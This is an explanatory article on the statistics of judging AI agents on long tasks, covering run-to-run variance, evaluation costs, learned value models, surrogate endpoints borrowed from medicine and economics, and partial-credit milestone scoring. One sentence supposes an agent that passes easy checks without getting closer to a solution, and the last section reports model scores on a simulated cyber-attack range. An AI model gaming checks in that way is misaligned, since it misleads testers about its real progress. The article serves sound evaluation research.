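# Low-variance intermediate signals for judging agents on long tasks

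## Why is the final result a noisy measure of an agent on long tasks?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line or a web browser, over many steps to carry out a task. Developers, buyers and government testers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with an automatic check of the end result. When a task takes a few minutes, a tester can repeat it often and cheaply. Agents now work for hours on a single task, and the check at the end usually returns one bit, success or failure. According to *Transect*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026), one of the main problems of current testing is that long evaluations cost too much to repeat often, so final scores alone give testers too little data.

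This is why there is interest in intermediate signals. An intermediate signal is any measurement other than the end result that helps to judge a run or an agent. How much these signals can help depends on what is wrong with the end result as a measure.

### Runs, outcomes and success rates

A run is one complete attempt at a task by an agent, including all its actions and observations. Many papers call this a "trajectory". A prefix is the part of a run up to a given step. The outcome is the final result in the world, regardless of what the agent wrote about it. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that says it has booked a flight, where the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

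An agent's success rate is the probability that a run succeeds, on one task or averaged over a set of tasks. Testers can only estimate it, using the share of their runs that succeed. "Agent" includes the software around the model (the harness), since the same model can have a very different success rate in a different harness. A sweep is one run on every task of a benchmark, and a published benchmark score often comes from a single sweep.

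An estimate of an agent's success rate can be wrong because of variance or bias. Suppose the true rate is 20% and a tester makes 50 runs. The tester expects 10 successes but could easily see 7 or 14, and would then report 14% or 28%. Variance is the spread of such estimates over repetitions of the evaluation, and more runs reduce it. Bias is the gap between an estimator's average and the true quantity, and more runs do not reduce it. If the automatic check wrongly rejects one correct solution in ten, the tester will report 18% on average, however many runs they make.

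For the variance there is a simple formula. Score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, and a single outcome with success rate p has variance p(1 − p). The average of n independent outcomes then has a standard error (its typical distance from the truth) of

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With a true success rate of p = 0.2 and n = 50 runs, the standard error of the measured success rate is 5.7 percentage points. The error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes four times as many runs.

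Comparing two agents is harder than measuring one, since both estimates are noisy. Suppose the true success rates are 20% and 25%. The tester wants a test that raises a false alarm only 5% of the time when the agents are equal (the 5% level), and that detects this real difference 80% of the time (80% power). The standard calculation for the number of runs per agent is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75] / (0.25 − 0.20)² ≈ 1,090,

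where 1.96 and 0.84 are the points of the normal curve that correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. A gap of ten points, 20% against 30%, would need only about 290.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 command-line tasks with a 90-minute limit, and the average run took 88.9 minutes and cost $10.79. At that price, comparing two agents with 1,090 runs each would cost about $12,000 per agent, or $24,000 in total. Each agent would also need about 1,600 hours of running time, though testers can run many copies in parallel.

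### What happens when the same agent repeats a benchmark

The formula assumes that outcomes vary from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, checked this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues where unit tests check whether the agent has fixed the problem. They combined three models with two harnesses and two sampling temperatures, which control how random the model's choice of words is. They ran each of the twelve combinations on the full benchmark ten times, for 60,000 runs in all.

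Within a combination, the best and worst of the ten sweeps differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. So a team that ran one sweep, changed nothing, and ran another could easily have reported a three-point improvement. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the typical noise level they found, detecting a true two-point difference takes about 9 sweeps per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36, or 18,000 runs.

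Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most probable next word, did not help. The standard deviation between sweeps still ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points and exceeded 1.5 in half of the temperature-0 combinations. Rounding in parallel hardware and the way a server groups requests can change which word the model picks when two are almost equally probable. In one pair of temperature-0 runs, the model wrote the same 93 tokens (word fragments), then "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

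This matters because testers do rely on temperature 0 for stability. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026), an evaluation of hallucinations in scientific agents, does so and omits error bars because of "prohibitive computational cost". The full evaluation cost about $350 for ten models and 1,295 queries, so a second run looks affordable, and it would have been more useful than the temperature setting.

For a SWE-bench agent that solves 34.4% of 500 tasks, the formula predicts a standard error of 2.1 points, but the ten sweeps of one such agent had a standard deviation of only 1.5. The formula gives a larger figure because it includes the variation from sampling those 500 tasks as well as the variation between runs, while the ten sweeps all used the same tasks. The agent's own randomness made up about half of the total variance in this case.

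### Where the noise comes from

The noise discussed so far comes from the agent's sampling. Scores also have three other sources of noise, which an intermediate signal can reduce much less.

The environment is one source of noise. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one model on the same command-line tasks under six memory and processor limits. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of tasks failed through infrastructure errors, often because a brief spike in memory use killed the machine. Without limits, the figure was 0.5% and the success rate was six points higher. The gain stayed within noise up to about three times the specified resources, since most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the agent could use heavier methods that the limits had ruled out. Extra memory had a smaller effect on SWE-bench, 1.54 points. Much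 of this is closer to bias than to noise, because a tester who keeps the strict limits will get the same depressed score every time. Anthropic also noticed that success rates changed with the time of day, probably because of server load. That would count as variance, but Anthropic did not measure it formally.

The grader can also make the final result wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* audited the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro and estimated that about 30% are broken. Some have tests so strict that they reject working solutions, and others have tests so weak that they accept incomplete ones. These errors push the score in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel, and every rerun repeats them. A grader can also give different results for the same solution. For version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a widely used set of command-line tasks,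 the maintainers repaired 19 tasks for flakiness or faulty specification. Checks placed partway through a task can have the same faults.

The choice of tasks is the source that testers most often forget. A benchmark is a sample from some larger population of tasks, and a different sample would have given a different score. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, write the variance of a score over M tasks with N runs each as

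τ²/M + q/(MN),

where τ² measures how much true success rates differ between tasks, and q is the average of p(1 − p) within a task. More runs per task shrink only the q term. In their simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, the correct standard error was 7.3 points. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which is far too confident. Removing every trace of run-to-run luck from that example would lower the error only from 7.3 to about 7.1.

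That number suggests that making better use of each run would add little precision, but it applies to estimating how well one agent would do on tasks in general. When two agents are compared, both can attempt the same tasks, which removes much of the variation in difficulty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found across many benchmarks that the models' own sampling then usually contributes more noise than the choice of tasks. In one comparison on SWE-bench Verified, between two training runs from the same starting point, the noise from task choice was about a sixth of the noise from sampling. Intermediate signals can help most in comparisons of this kind.

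### Why length makes it worse

If a run can only succeed or fail, the variance of its outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. This is never more than 0.25, its value at p = 0.5, however long the run. Bjarnason and colleagues expect variance to grow as tasks get longer, because an early difference has more steps in which to spread. That is plausible for the path a run takes, but their experiment did not vary task length. The more certain problems with length are that each outcome takes more time and compute to obtain and that successes may become too rare to count.

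The first issue is cost. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected prices for a single sweep of SWE-bench Verified by three leading models. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the earlier benchmark to 77 tasks and three hours per run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (Hugging Face, 2026) includes an estimate for PaperBench, where agents spend up to 12 hours replicating a machine-learning paper. The last column of the table applies the worked example's 1,090 runs to each benchmark.

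| Benchmark | One run | One sweep | 1,090 runs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks) | $1.43–$1.87 | $715–$935 | $1,600–$2,000 | Shi and colleagues |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench (46 tasks, 90 minutes) | $3.62–$25.77 | $167–$1,185 | $3,900–$28,000 | Li and colleagues |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 (77 tasks, 3 hours) | $3.71–$397 | $285–$30,581 | $4,000–$433,000 | Li and colleagues |
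| PaperBench (20 papers, 12 hours) | about $475 | about $9,500 | about $518,000 | Hugging Face |

Prices differ so much between models that the ranges overlap, but the top of the range climbs steeply, partly because the agent sends its whole history back to the model at every step, which makes late steps cost more than early ones. In the three-hour benchmark, the first hour accounted for 18% of the spending and 58% of the successes, while the second hour accounted for 31% of the spending and the third for 51%. These estimates ignore the discounts that providers give for repeated text, so the true increase is less steep. Between 83% and 99% of each model's spending went on tasks it never solved, for which the final result is only a zero.

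Repeating runs multiplies these costs. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* project spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, covering nine models and nine benchmarks. Hugging Face estimates that running the same evaluation eight times would cost around $320,000. Tasks also keep getting longer. Terminal-Bench now allows eight hours for each task, and one model used 21.6 billion tokens for its leaderboard entry.

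The harder problem is estimating the success rate when successes are rare. If an agent succeeds once in a thousand runs, the first success takes 1,000 runs on average, and a tester who makes exactly 1,000 has a 37% chance of seeing none. At $11 a run, those 1,000 runs cost $11,000. Estimating the rate to within a tenth of its value would take about 100 successes, which means 100,000 runs and $1.1 million. The problem already appears in the 46-task benchmark, where 10 of the 17 models completed no task fully. If those tasks are a fair sample of their kind, zero out of 46 is compatible with any success rate from 0 to about 6%, so the ten models could have quite different success rates despite identical final results. Scores for partly finished tasks do separate them, which is one reason benchmark designers have turned to partial credit.

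### Replacing the outcome or correcting it

A tester can put an intermediate signal to two quite different uses, and much confusion comes from mixing them up.

One way to use an intermediate signal is to score the run by it instead of by the final result. Shi and colleagues do this with a program trained on other agents' runs. The program predicts the result from the run so far, stops the run once its confidence is high enough, and records the prediction as the score. On SWE-bench Verified, this changed the measured success rates by 1.1 points on average, which is less than the variation of about 1.5 points due to luck in a single sweep. Averaging nine sweeps would cut that variation to 0.5 points, but it would not remove any systematic part of the 1.1-point change. The method also depends on the link between signal and success, which may not hold for a new agent.

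The other use is to correct the outcome. Suppose each run of a task starts from an easy or a hard position, drawn at random with equal chances, and one agent happened to get the easy position in 60% of its runs. The tester knows that the long-run share is 50%, so the excess is luck, and can subtract its estimated effect. In symbols, the outcome Y becomes

Y − c(X − μ),

where X is the signal, μ its known average and c a number that sets the size of the correction. The term in brackets averages zero, so the corrected score has the same mean as the outcome itself. This holds even if X has nothing to do with success, in which case the correction adds a little variance and no bias. The conditions are that μ really is the average of X for the agent under test, and that the tester does not tune c on the same runs. For long tasks they can be hard to meet, and the tester still has to pay for finished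 runs.

The signals themselves come in several kinds:

- Milestone checks test whether a run has reached certain checkable states on the way to the goal, and their weighted share gives a partial-credit score.
- Stage-by-stage success rates measure how often an agent gets through each part of a task, so that a tester can try to multiply them into a chance of finishing the whole.
- Control variates are quantities with a known average, like the starting position above, that a tester subtracts from the outcome to cancel luck.
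- Learned value models estimate, from the prefix, the probability that the agent will go on to succeed.
- Scores for single steps, usually from a process reward model (a model trained for that purpose), rate each action as the agent takes it.

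## What must an intermediate signal do to stand in for the final result?

The ideal substitute for a run's outcome is V, the probability partway through the run that it will end in success. If the agent could continue many times from the same point, V would be the share of continuations that succeeded. The value function gives V for every prefix, which is the run up to a given point. At the start of a task, V equals the agent's success rate on that task, and at the end it is 1 for success or 0 for failure. In a debugging task, for example, V rises when the agent finds the bug and falls when it deletes the wrong file.

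V has the right average. If a tester stops every run after an hour and records V, the mean over many runs is the success rate. V also varies less than the outcome. With Y for the outcome, as before, and E for an average over runs,

Var(Y) = Var(V) + E[V(1 − V)].

Var(V) comes from luck the run has already had when the tester reads V, such as opening the right file early, and E[V(1 − V)] comes from luck after that point. Scoring runs by V leaves out the second term, which is never negative, so V cannot have a higher variance than Y.

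Suppose half of an agent's runs reach a state with V = 0.6 after an hour, and the other half reach one with V = 0.2, where V is the probability of success from that state. The overall success rate is 0.4, so a single outcome has variance 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. V is always 0.2 away from its mean, so its variance is 0.04. The other 0.20 comes from chance events after the first hour. Ten runs scored by V therefore estimate the success rate as precisely as sixty scored by outcome.

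An earlier reading removes more luck, but V is then harder to know. V has no variance at the start of the task, but a tester who knew it then would already know the success rate and would not need to run the agent.

### How much bias is tolerable?

In practice nobody knows V, and testers use a value model that approximates it. Suppose the model in the example overestimates V by 0.1 on average. The usual measure of total error is the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. With n runs it is

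0.04/n + 0.01 for the value model, and 0.24/n for outcomes.

The two are equal at n = 20. The table gives the square roots, which are typical errors in percentage points.

| Runs | Error using outcomes | Error using the value model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21.9 | 13.4 |
| 20 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 10.2 |
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 10.0 |

For a bias of b, the break-even point is E[V(1 − V)]/b² runs. If E[V(1 − V)] is 0.2, a bias of 0.05 puts it at 80 runs and a bias of 0.01 at 2,000. Proxies therefore help most when runs are few. A developer who has time for only five eight-hour runs should accept a bias that would be too large for a study with five hundred.

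Prefixes take less compute than full runs, but this changes the calculation little. Even with unlimited prefixes that took no compute, the value model's error would still be 10 points, which 24 finished runs would match.

A biased value model can still compare two agents correctly if its bias is the same for both. If it overrates each agent by 0.1, for example, the measured gap between them is still right. The gap is wrong if the model overrates one agent more than the other.

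### Where the extra precision comes from

Medical statisticians faced the same issue decades ago. A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement, such as tumour size, that stands in for a result that takes longer to observe, such as death. In *On the use of surrogate end points in randomized trials*, Begg and Leung discuss a calculation for a breast-cancer screening trial, which implied that predicting mortality from early signs would give nearly three times as much information as observing the deaths. They accepted the mathematics but thought the reasoning flawed, and it does sound odd that predicted deaths could be more informative than observed ones.

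Baker, Izmirlian and Kipnis (2005) explain in *Resolving paradoxes involving surrogate end points* where the extra precision comes from. A forecast needs a known link between the early sign and the final result. The analyst either assumes that this link is the same in every treatment group or learns it from a larger earlier trial. With neither the assumption nor the larger trial, there is no gain in precision.

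The two-state example works the same way. Suppose the tester does not know the values 0.6 and 0.2, and has to estimate them from N earlier finished runs. The variance of the estimated success rate is then about

0.04/n + 0.20/N.

If N equals n, the total variance is 0.24/n, the same as from outcomes alone. If N is ten times n, it falls to 0.06/n, a quarter of that. But if the earlier runs came from the same agent on the same task, the tester could have averaged their outcomes and got a variance of 0.024/n. A learned value model can therefore replace outcomes and greatly reduce variance only if what it learned from other agents also holds for the new one.

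### Why a good signal can misrank two agents

That is a strong condition, because V is specific to one agent. Milletarì and Kundu point out that a task's success probability measures its difficulty relative to the agent under test. The same applies to a half-finished task. A correct plan with half the code written is worth more to an agent that can finish the code than to one that can't.

In the table below, agent A is the agent from the example. Agent B reaches the good state more often but is worse at finishing from either state. The last column applies A's values of 0.6 and 0.2 to both agents.

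| Agent | Reaches good state | Succeeds from good state | Succeeds from bad state | True success rate | Score from A's values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| B | 70% | 40% | 10% | 31% | 48% |

The value model is perfect for A, but it still ranks the agents wrongly. More runs would only make the tester more confident in the wrong ranking.

B violates a condition known in medicine as Prentice's criterion, which Prentice proposed in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989). The criterion requires that, given the history of the surrogate, the rate of the true endpoint does not depend on the treatment. For agents, this means that once a tester knows the signal, knowing which agent produced the run must not improve the forecast of the final result.

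When the criterion fails, an intermediate signal can even rank two agents in the wrong order. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) defines the surrogate paradox as a case where a treatment improves the surrogate, the surrogate improves the true endpoint, and yet the treatment makes the true endpoint worse. Agent B fits this definition because it reaches the good state more often than A, and the good state helps both agents, but B succeeds less often. In a similar medical case, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which are a warning sign of sudden death. In a randomised trial of two such drugs, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

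A strong correlation between signal and outcome does not rule this out, because individuals with a better signal may have better outcomes even if treatments that improve the signal don't improve the outcome. *Individual- and trial-level surrogacy in colorectal cancer* (Buyse, Burzykowski and colleagues, 2008) therefore requires a correlation both between individuals and between treatment effects. In ten trials of early colorectal cancer, with 10,255 patients, the time a patient stayed free of disease had a rank correlation of 0.96 with survival, and the treatments' effects on the two measures had a correlation of 0.94. In another set of trials, patients whose tumours shrank lived longer, but a treatment's effect on shrinkage was a very poor predictor of its effect on survival.

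In agent evaluation, a run corresponds to a patient and an agent to a treatment. Showing that runs with a high signal succeed more often is easier than showing that the signal ranks agents correctly, and it requires only one agent. Testing the ranking requires signals and outcomes from many agents, preferably of quite different quality. Buyse and colleagues analyzed ten trials of advanced cancer, and a single extreme trial raised the correlation between treatment effects on the intermediate and final outcomes from 0.74 to 0.99. Similarly, including one very weak model in a small set of agents could make the signal seem better at ranking agents than it is.

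They also calculate the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts any effect on survival. In early disease, a treatment had to cut the risk of recurrence or death by at least 7% to reach that threshold. A benchmark designer with enough agents could use the same method to calculate how large a gap between agents on an intermediate signal must be to predict a gap in success rate.

### Combining several signals

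Economists have the same problem with policies whose effects take years to appear. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one forecast of the long-term result. They fit the forecast on one dataset, where the long-term result is available, and then compare average forecasts between the treated and untreated groups of an experiment. The difference equals the true long-term effect under three assumptions:

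- Within the experiment, treatment is as good as random, given what the analyst knows about people beforehand.
- Prentice's criterion holds for the early measurements taken together.
- The early measurements predict the result equally well in both datasets, an assumption that Athey and colleagues call comparability.

A tester can usually satisfy the random-assignment condition by giving every agent the same tasks. Comparability is harder to satisfy, because a new harness or a longer time limit can change how often a given halfway state leads to success, even for the same model.

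Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s, where a randomised trial had followed people for nine years. The programme raised average employment over that period by 6.4 percentage points. A forecast fitted on three other sites, using the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare data, estimated the effect at 6.1 points, with a standard error 35% smaller than that of the nine-year estimate. Matching that precision without the forecast would take about 2.4 times as many participants. The effect on employment in those six quarters was 11.7 points, which overstates the nine-year effect because the programme's early benefit faded. The forecast was far too low, at 1.1 points, when it used only one quarter of data.

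Athey and colleagues could check Prentice's criterion directly because they also had the final results. They predicted the long-term result from the early measurements, then added a variable for whether the person was in the programme. With three or fewer quarters of early measurements, that variable still mattered a lot, so the measurements had missed part of the programme's effect. A tester with a stock of finished agent runs can easily do the same test by predicting success from the signal, adding the agent's identity, and checking whether the prediction improves. Without finished runs from the agents being compared, the tester has to assume the criterion holds, because data on the signal alone can't check it.

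Several signals are usually safer than one. Athey and colleagues give the example of a forecast of purchases from clicks, trained on informative advertisements. It overestimates purchases from clickbait, which attracts clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the website as a second signal reduces the error, because clickbait does not increase that time. An agent that passes easy checks without getting closer to a solution would cause the same problem, and more varied checks would help for the same reason.

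The largest practical test of intermediate signals comes from Netflix. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared forecasts from 14 days of data with the effects measured at 63 days. The statistical conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but the forecasts found only 65% to 79% of the changes that the 63-day data showed to be clear improvements. High overall agreement is easy to reach if most changes make no detectable difference, which could also be the case for small updates to an agent.

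### Prediction across agents, tasks and runs

An intermediate signal can predict success across tasks by reflecting which are easy, across agents by reflecting which are better, or across runs of one agent on one task by reflecting which are going well. Papers often report one number that mixes these three kinds of prediction.

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, illustrate the problem with two SWE-bench tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that ignores the runs and gives every attempt its task's average success rate has an AUROC (the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure) of 0.90 over all twenty runs. Within either task, its AUROC is exactly 0.5, no better than guessing, because all ten attempts get the same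 score.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that in full benchmarks, more than 99.93% of the success–failure pairs behind the usual pooled AUROC compare different tasks or different models. A predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945. So a signal can reach 0.9 without containing any information about the run itself.

A value model that has learned only the difficulty of tasks will give identical scores to two agents that attempt the same tasks, whatever the agents do. Its scores are useful for deciding which tasks to spend money on, but not for comparing agents.

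A signal can be related to success in one way among a single agent's runs and in the opposite way across agents. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 coding-agent runs, in which an agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones. When different agents were compared on the same task, the relationship was often reversed. A tester who learned from one agent that shorter runs are more likely to succeed, and then used length to compare agents, could easily prefer the worse one.

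### Calibration and ranking

AUROC is also limited because it depends only on the order of the predictions, and this matters more for estimating success rates. Halving every prediction leaves the AUROC unchanged but halves the estimated success rate.

Estimating a success rate requires calibration, meaning that about 70% of the runs with a forecast of 70% succeed. A calibrated model may still be unable to rank runs. If the example agent succeeds on 40% of its runs, a model that predicts 40% for every run is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which runs are more likely to succeed. Ranking is enough for choosing which of several runs to continue, but forecasts that replace outcomes must be right on average for each agent separately. A model can look well calibrated over a pool of agents while overrating a weaker agent by 10 percentage points and underrating a stronger one by 10, which would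 hide a true gap of 20 points between them.

The Brier score, introduced for weather forecasting in 1950, is sensitive to both properties. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. It is a strictly proper scoring rule, so only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) uses it to evaluate language models for that reason.

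A good Brier score is weak evidence that a value model can replace outcomes. In the two-state example, the true V has an expected Brier score of 0.20, and a constant forecast of 0.4 has 0.24. Adding 0.1 to every value of V worsens the score only to 0.21, which is still better than the constant's, but the same bias made the model worse than plain outcomes over more than 20 runs. Most of a single run's expected Brier score comes from luck later in the run, and averaging over many runs removes that luck but not the bias. A tester should therefore also report the average forecast minus the average outcome for each agent.

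Some miscalibration is visible before any outcome arrives. If runs that have already ended count as 1 or 0, the average of the true V over a set of runs should be the same after one hour as after two, apart from noise. If a value model's average forecast climbs steadily as runs go on, at least some of its forecasts are wrong. A stable average does not show that the forecasts are right, since a model that is 0.1 too high throughout would pass this check until the outcomes came in.

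### Signal-to-noise ratios and continuous metrics

Lower variance doesn't help if the differences between agents shrink in proportion to the noise. Dividing every score by ten cuts the variance a hundredfold but makes no two agents easier to tell apart. The number of runs needed to compare two agents depends on the square of the ratio of the noise to the gap between them. Distinguishing success rates of 20% and 25% took about 1,090 runs per agent. If the same agents differed by 3 points on an intermediate signal with a standard deviation of 10 points between runs, the comparison would need about 175 runs per agent.

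Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to benchmarks for language models in training in *Signal and Noise*. They defined signal as the largest difference between any two models' scores, divided by the mean score. They defined noise as the standard deviation of one model's score over its last few checkpoints (versions saved during training), also divided by the mean. They tested how often the ranking of small models trained on different data matched the ranking of larger models trained on the same data. The ratio of signal to noise explained about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how often the rankings matched, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted this well.

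One way to raise the ratio is to replace a pass-or-fail score with a continuous one. Heineman and colleagues used the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, expressed as bits per byte of text. This probability can change even if the model never solves the problem, so the metric can vary while accuracy stays near zero.

| Benchmark | Ratio, usual score | Ratio, bits per byte | Correct rankings, usual score | Correct rankings, bits per byte |
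|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
| SQuAD (reading) | 23.8 | 29.0 | 59.7% | 61.7% |

The gains are largest where small models almost always fail, as agents do on very long tasks. But a higher ratio does not guarantee better predictions. When Heineman and colleagues predicted a large model's score on SQuAD from smaller models, the error rose from 7.6% to 27.8% with the continuous metric, even though it had a better ratio.

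The term "signal-to-noise ratio" also has more than one meaning. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which screens Portuguese benchmarks, defines it as the mean score divided by its standard deviation. By that definition, a benchmark on which every model scores a steady 90% has a high ratio, although it cannot distinguish between the models. *Tucano 2 Cool* guards against this by also checking whether scores rise as training goes on.

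Bits per byte is hard to apply to agents. It requires a reference solution and the model's probabilities, which outside testers often can't access. A long task usually has many valid solutions, and an agent may assign a low probability to the reference because it would solve the task another way. The metric also doesn't measure whether the agent would notice a failing test and recover. Heineman and colleagues measured noise between checkpoints of a model in training, so their ratios are weak evidence of how much runs of a finished agent vary.

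## What does partial credit reveal that pass or fail hides?

Outside testers can rarely compute bits per byte for an agent, but giving partial credit for milestones is a simpler way to get a finer score than pass or fail. Partial credit and success rate measure different things, and they sometimes rank agents in opposite orders.

### How designers build the score

Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the set of 46 command-line tasks with a 90-minute limit, uses the standard formula. When a run ends, a program inspects the files and services it left behind and gives each subtask k a score rₖ between 0 and 1. If wₖ is the weight of subtask k, the score for the whole run is

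R = Σ wₖrₖ / Σ wₖ.

Subtasks have equal weights unless the designer wants the final goal to count for more. Suppose a task has three preparatory subtasks, each with weight 1, and a final goal with weight 2. A run that completes two of the subtasks, gets half credit for the third and misses the goal scores 2.5/5 = 0.5.

Some subtasks are yes-or-no checks, such as whether a service responds on the right port. Others allow partial credit. If the agent has to reproduce a published measurement, for example, its credit can fall linearly as the error grows. Li and colleagues put most of the weight on hidden test cases that are harder than the examples the agent can see, so patching the visible examples earns little.

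Li and colleagues convert R back into pass or fail by counting a run as a pass if R is at least 0.95. The average pass rate across their models was 6.4% at that threshold and 3.2% at a threshold of 1.0, so half of the passes at 0.95 fell slightly short of the full task.

Unlike checks on the agent's steps, checks on the final state don't penalise an unexpected route to the goal. *PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) compares a PowerPoint file before and after the agent edits it, and ignores how the agent made the changes.

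Milestones often depend on each other. *MINEEXPLORER* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a prerequisite graph to show which milestones an agent must complete before others. It contains 813 tasks in the game Minecraft, each with one to four milestones. The instructions leave out some prerequisites, so an agent told to mine a block may have to work out that it needs a tool. A simple rule checks each milestone, for example by testing whether the agent holds a certain item. An agent that never gets the tool also misses every milestone that depends on it.

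### Gates for required conditions

A plain average lets a run make up for a missing requirement with optional extras. Some designers prevent this with a gate, a rule that sets the score to zero if a required condition fails. Gandhi and colleagues describe a strict version in Mind2Web 2, a benchmark of long web searches. The score is 0 if any required check fails, and otherwise it is the average of the optional checks.

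Gandhi and colleagues found that this rule often gave no credit for real progress on their 120 PowerPoint tasks. They average the required checks instead and subtract a penalty for failed optional ones:

score = max(0, a − 0.3(1 − b)),

where a is the average score on the required checks and b the average on the optional ones. The optional checks include whether the agent left the other slides alone. The table applies each rule to a task with four required and two optional checks.

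| Required checks passed | Optional checks passed | Plain average | Mind2Web 2 | PPT-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 of 2 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

An agent that does nothing passes both optional checks, since it has not touched any other slides. A plain average would give it a third of the points, while the other two rules give it none. Mind2Web 2's rule suits tasks where a result with a missing requirement is useless. But if agents rarely meet every requirement, most scores will be zero again and the tester gains little. PPT-Eval's rule keeps more detail, but a run can score 0.75 even if it misses a change the user asked for.

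### Differences among agents that fail

In the first version of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 17 models attempted each task once, for a total of 782 runs. Only 50 runs (6.4%) reached the 0.95 threshold for a pass. Another 241 (30.8%) scored below 0.05, and the remaining 491 (62.8%) made partial progress. Pass-or-fail scoring would give all 491 the same zero as the 241. Yet 90 of the 491 were near-misses that scored at least 0.75, almost twice the number of passes.

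Ten models had no passes at the strict threshold of 1.0. Two of them, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20, also had none at 0.95, but their average scores were 0.25 and 0.10. Kimi K2.6 had five near-misses, the best scoring 0.94.

Partial credit separates some tied models less convincingly. Four models passed exactly one task at 0.95, and their average scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.32. If a model's score on a task typically varies by 0.2 between runs, the difference between two averages over 46 tasks has a standard error of about 0.04, so a gap of 0.05 could easily be luck.

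Across the 17 models, pass rate and average score had a rank correlation of only 0.74 (1 would mean identical rankings). Li and colleagues conclude that the two measure different aspects of performance. That is probably right, but noise would also lower the correlation. Fourteen of the models passed three or fewer of the 46 tasks, and the difference between two passes and three could easily be chance.

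The scores also help explain failures. About 79% of the failed runs ran out of time, and these were mostly far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. In 14 other failed runs, the agent stopped on its own with a score of at least 0.75. Seven models did this on the same legal task, with about 20 minutes left. More time might help the runs that timed out, but the agents that stopped early needed to check their work better.

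*MacAgentBench* (Fu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents on 676 Mac desktop tasks, of which 140 involve several applications and have between two and seven checkpoints. Two versions of UI-TARS, a model trained to operate a screen, each completed two of the 140 tasks (1.4%), but the larger version had an average checkpoint score of 12.9%, against 8.9% for the smaller one. The larger version also completed more of the full set of tasks, 13.2% against 9.8%, so the checkpoint scores probably rank the two versions correctly. The 140 tasks are 35 original tasks in four variants each, so they provide less evidence than 140 separate tasks would.

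A benchmark of short research tasks has a similar pattern. Wang, Lv and colleagues (*Act As a Real Researcher*, 2026) tested 20 combinations of model and harness on 82 tasks, most of which take under ten minutes. Depending on the combination, failed runs still passed 52% to 66% of their tests on average, and failed runs by stronger models tended to score higher. With about 6.4 tests per task, even the 66% rate means failed runs missed about two tests on average, although the paper describes failed agents as "tripping on a single one". Wang and colleagues still use pass or fail for their headline results, partly because an incomplete set of tests could give the wrong partial credit to a valid approach.

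### Steps through a simulated attack

Partial credit matters most when a benchmark consists of a single very long task. The Last Ones is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test how well models can carry out an attack. An agent's score is the share of the attack's 32 steps that it completes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results on this range for five models, with five runs per model and up to 100 million tokens per run. With five runs, a model's measured success rate can take only six values (0%, 20%, 40% and so on), while its average share of steps completed can take 161.

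The oldest of the five models, Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, stopped completing new steps well before the token limit, and McFadyen and colleagues think it had reached the limit of its ability. Three later models were still completing new steps near the token limit. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, levelled off at a high share of the steps and was the first model to complete both the institute's ranges.

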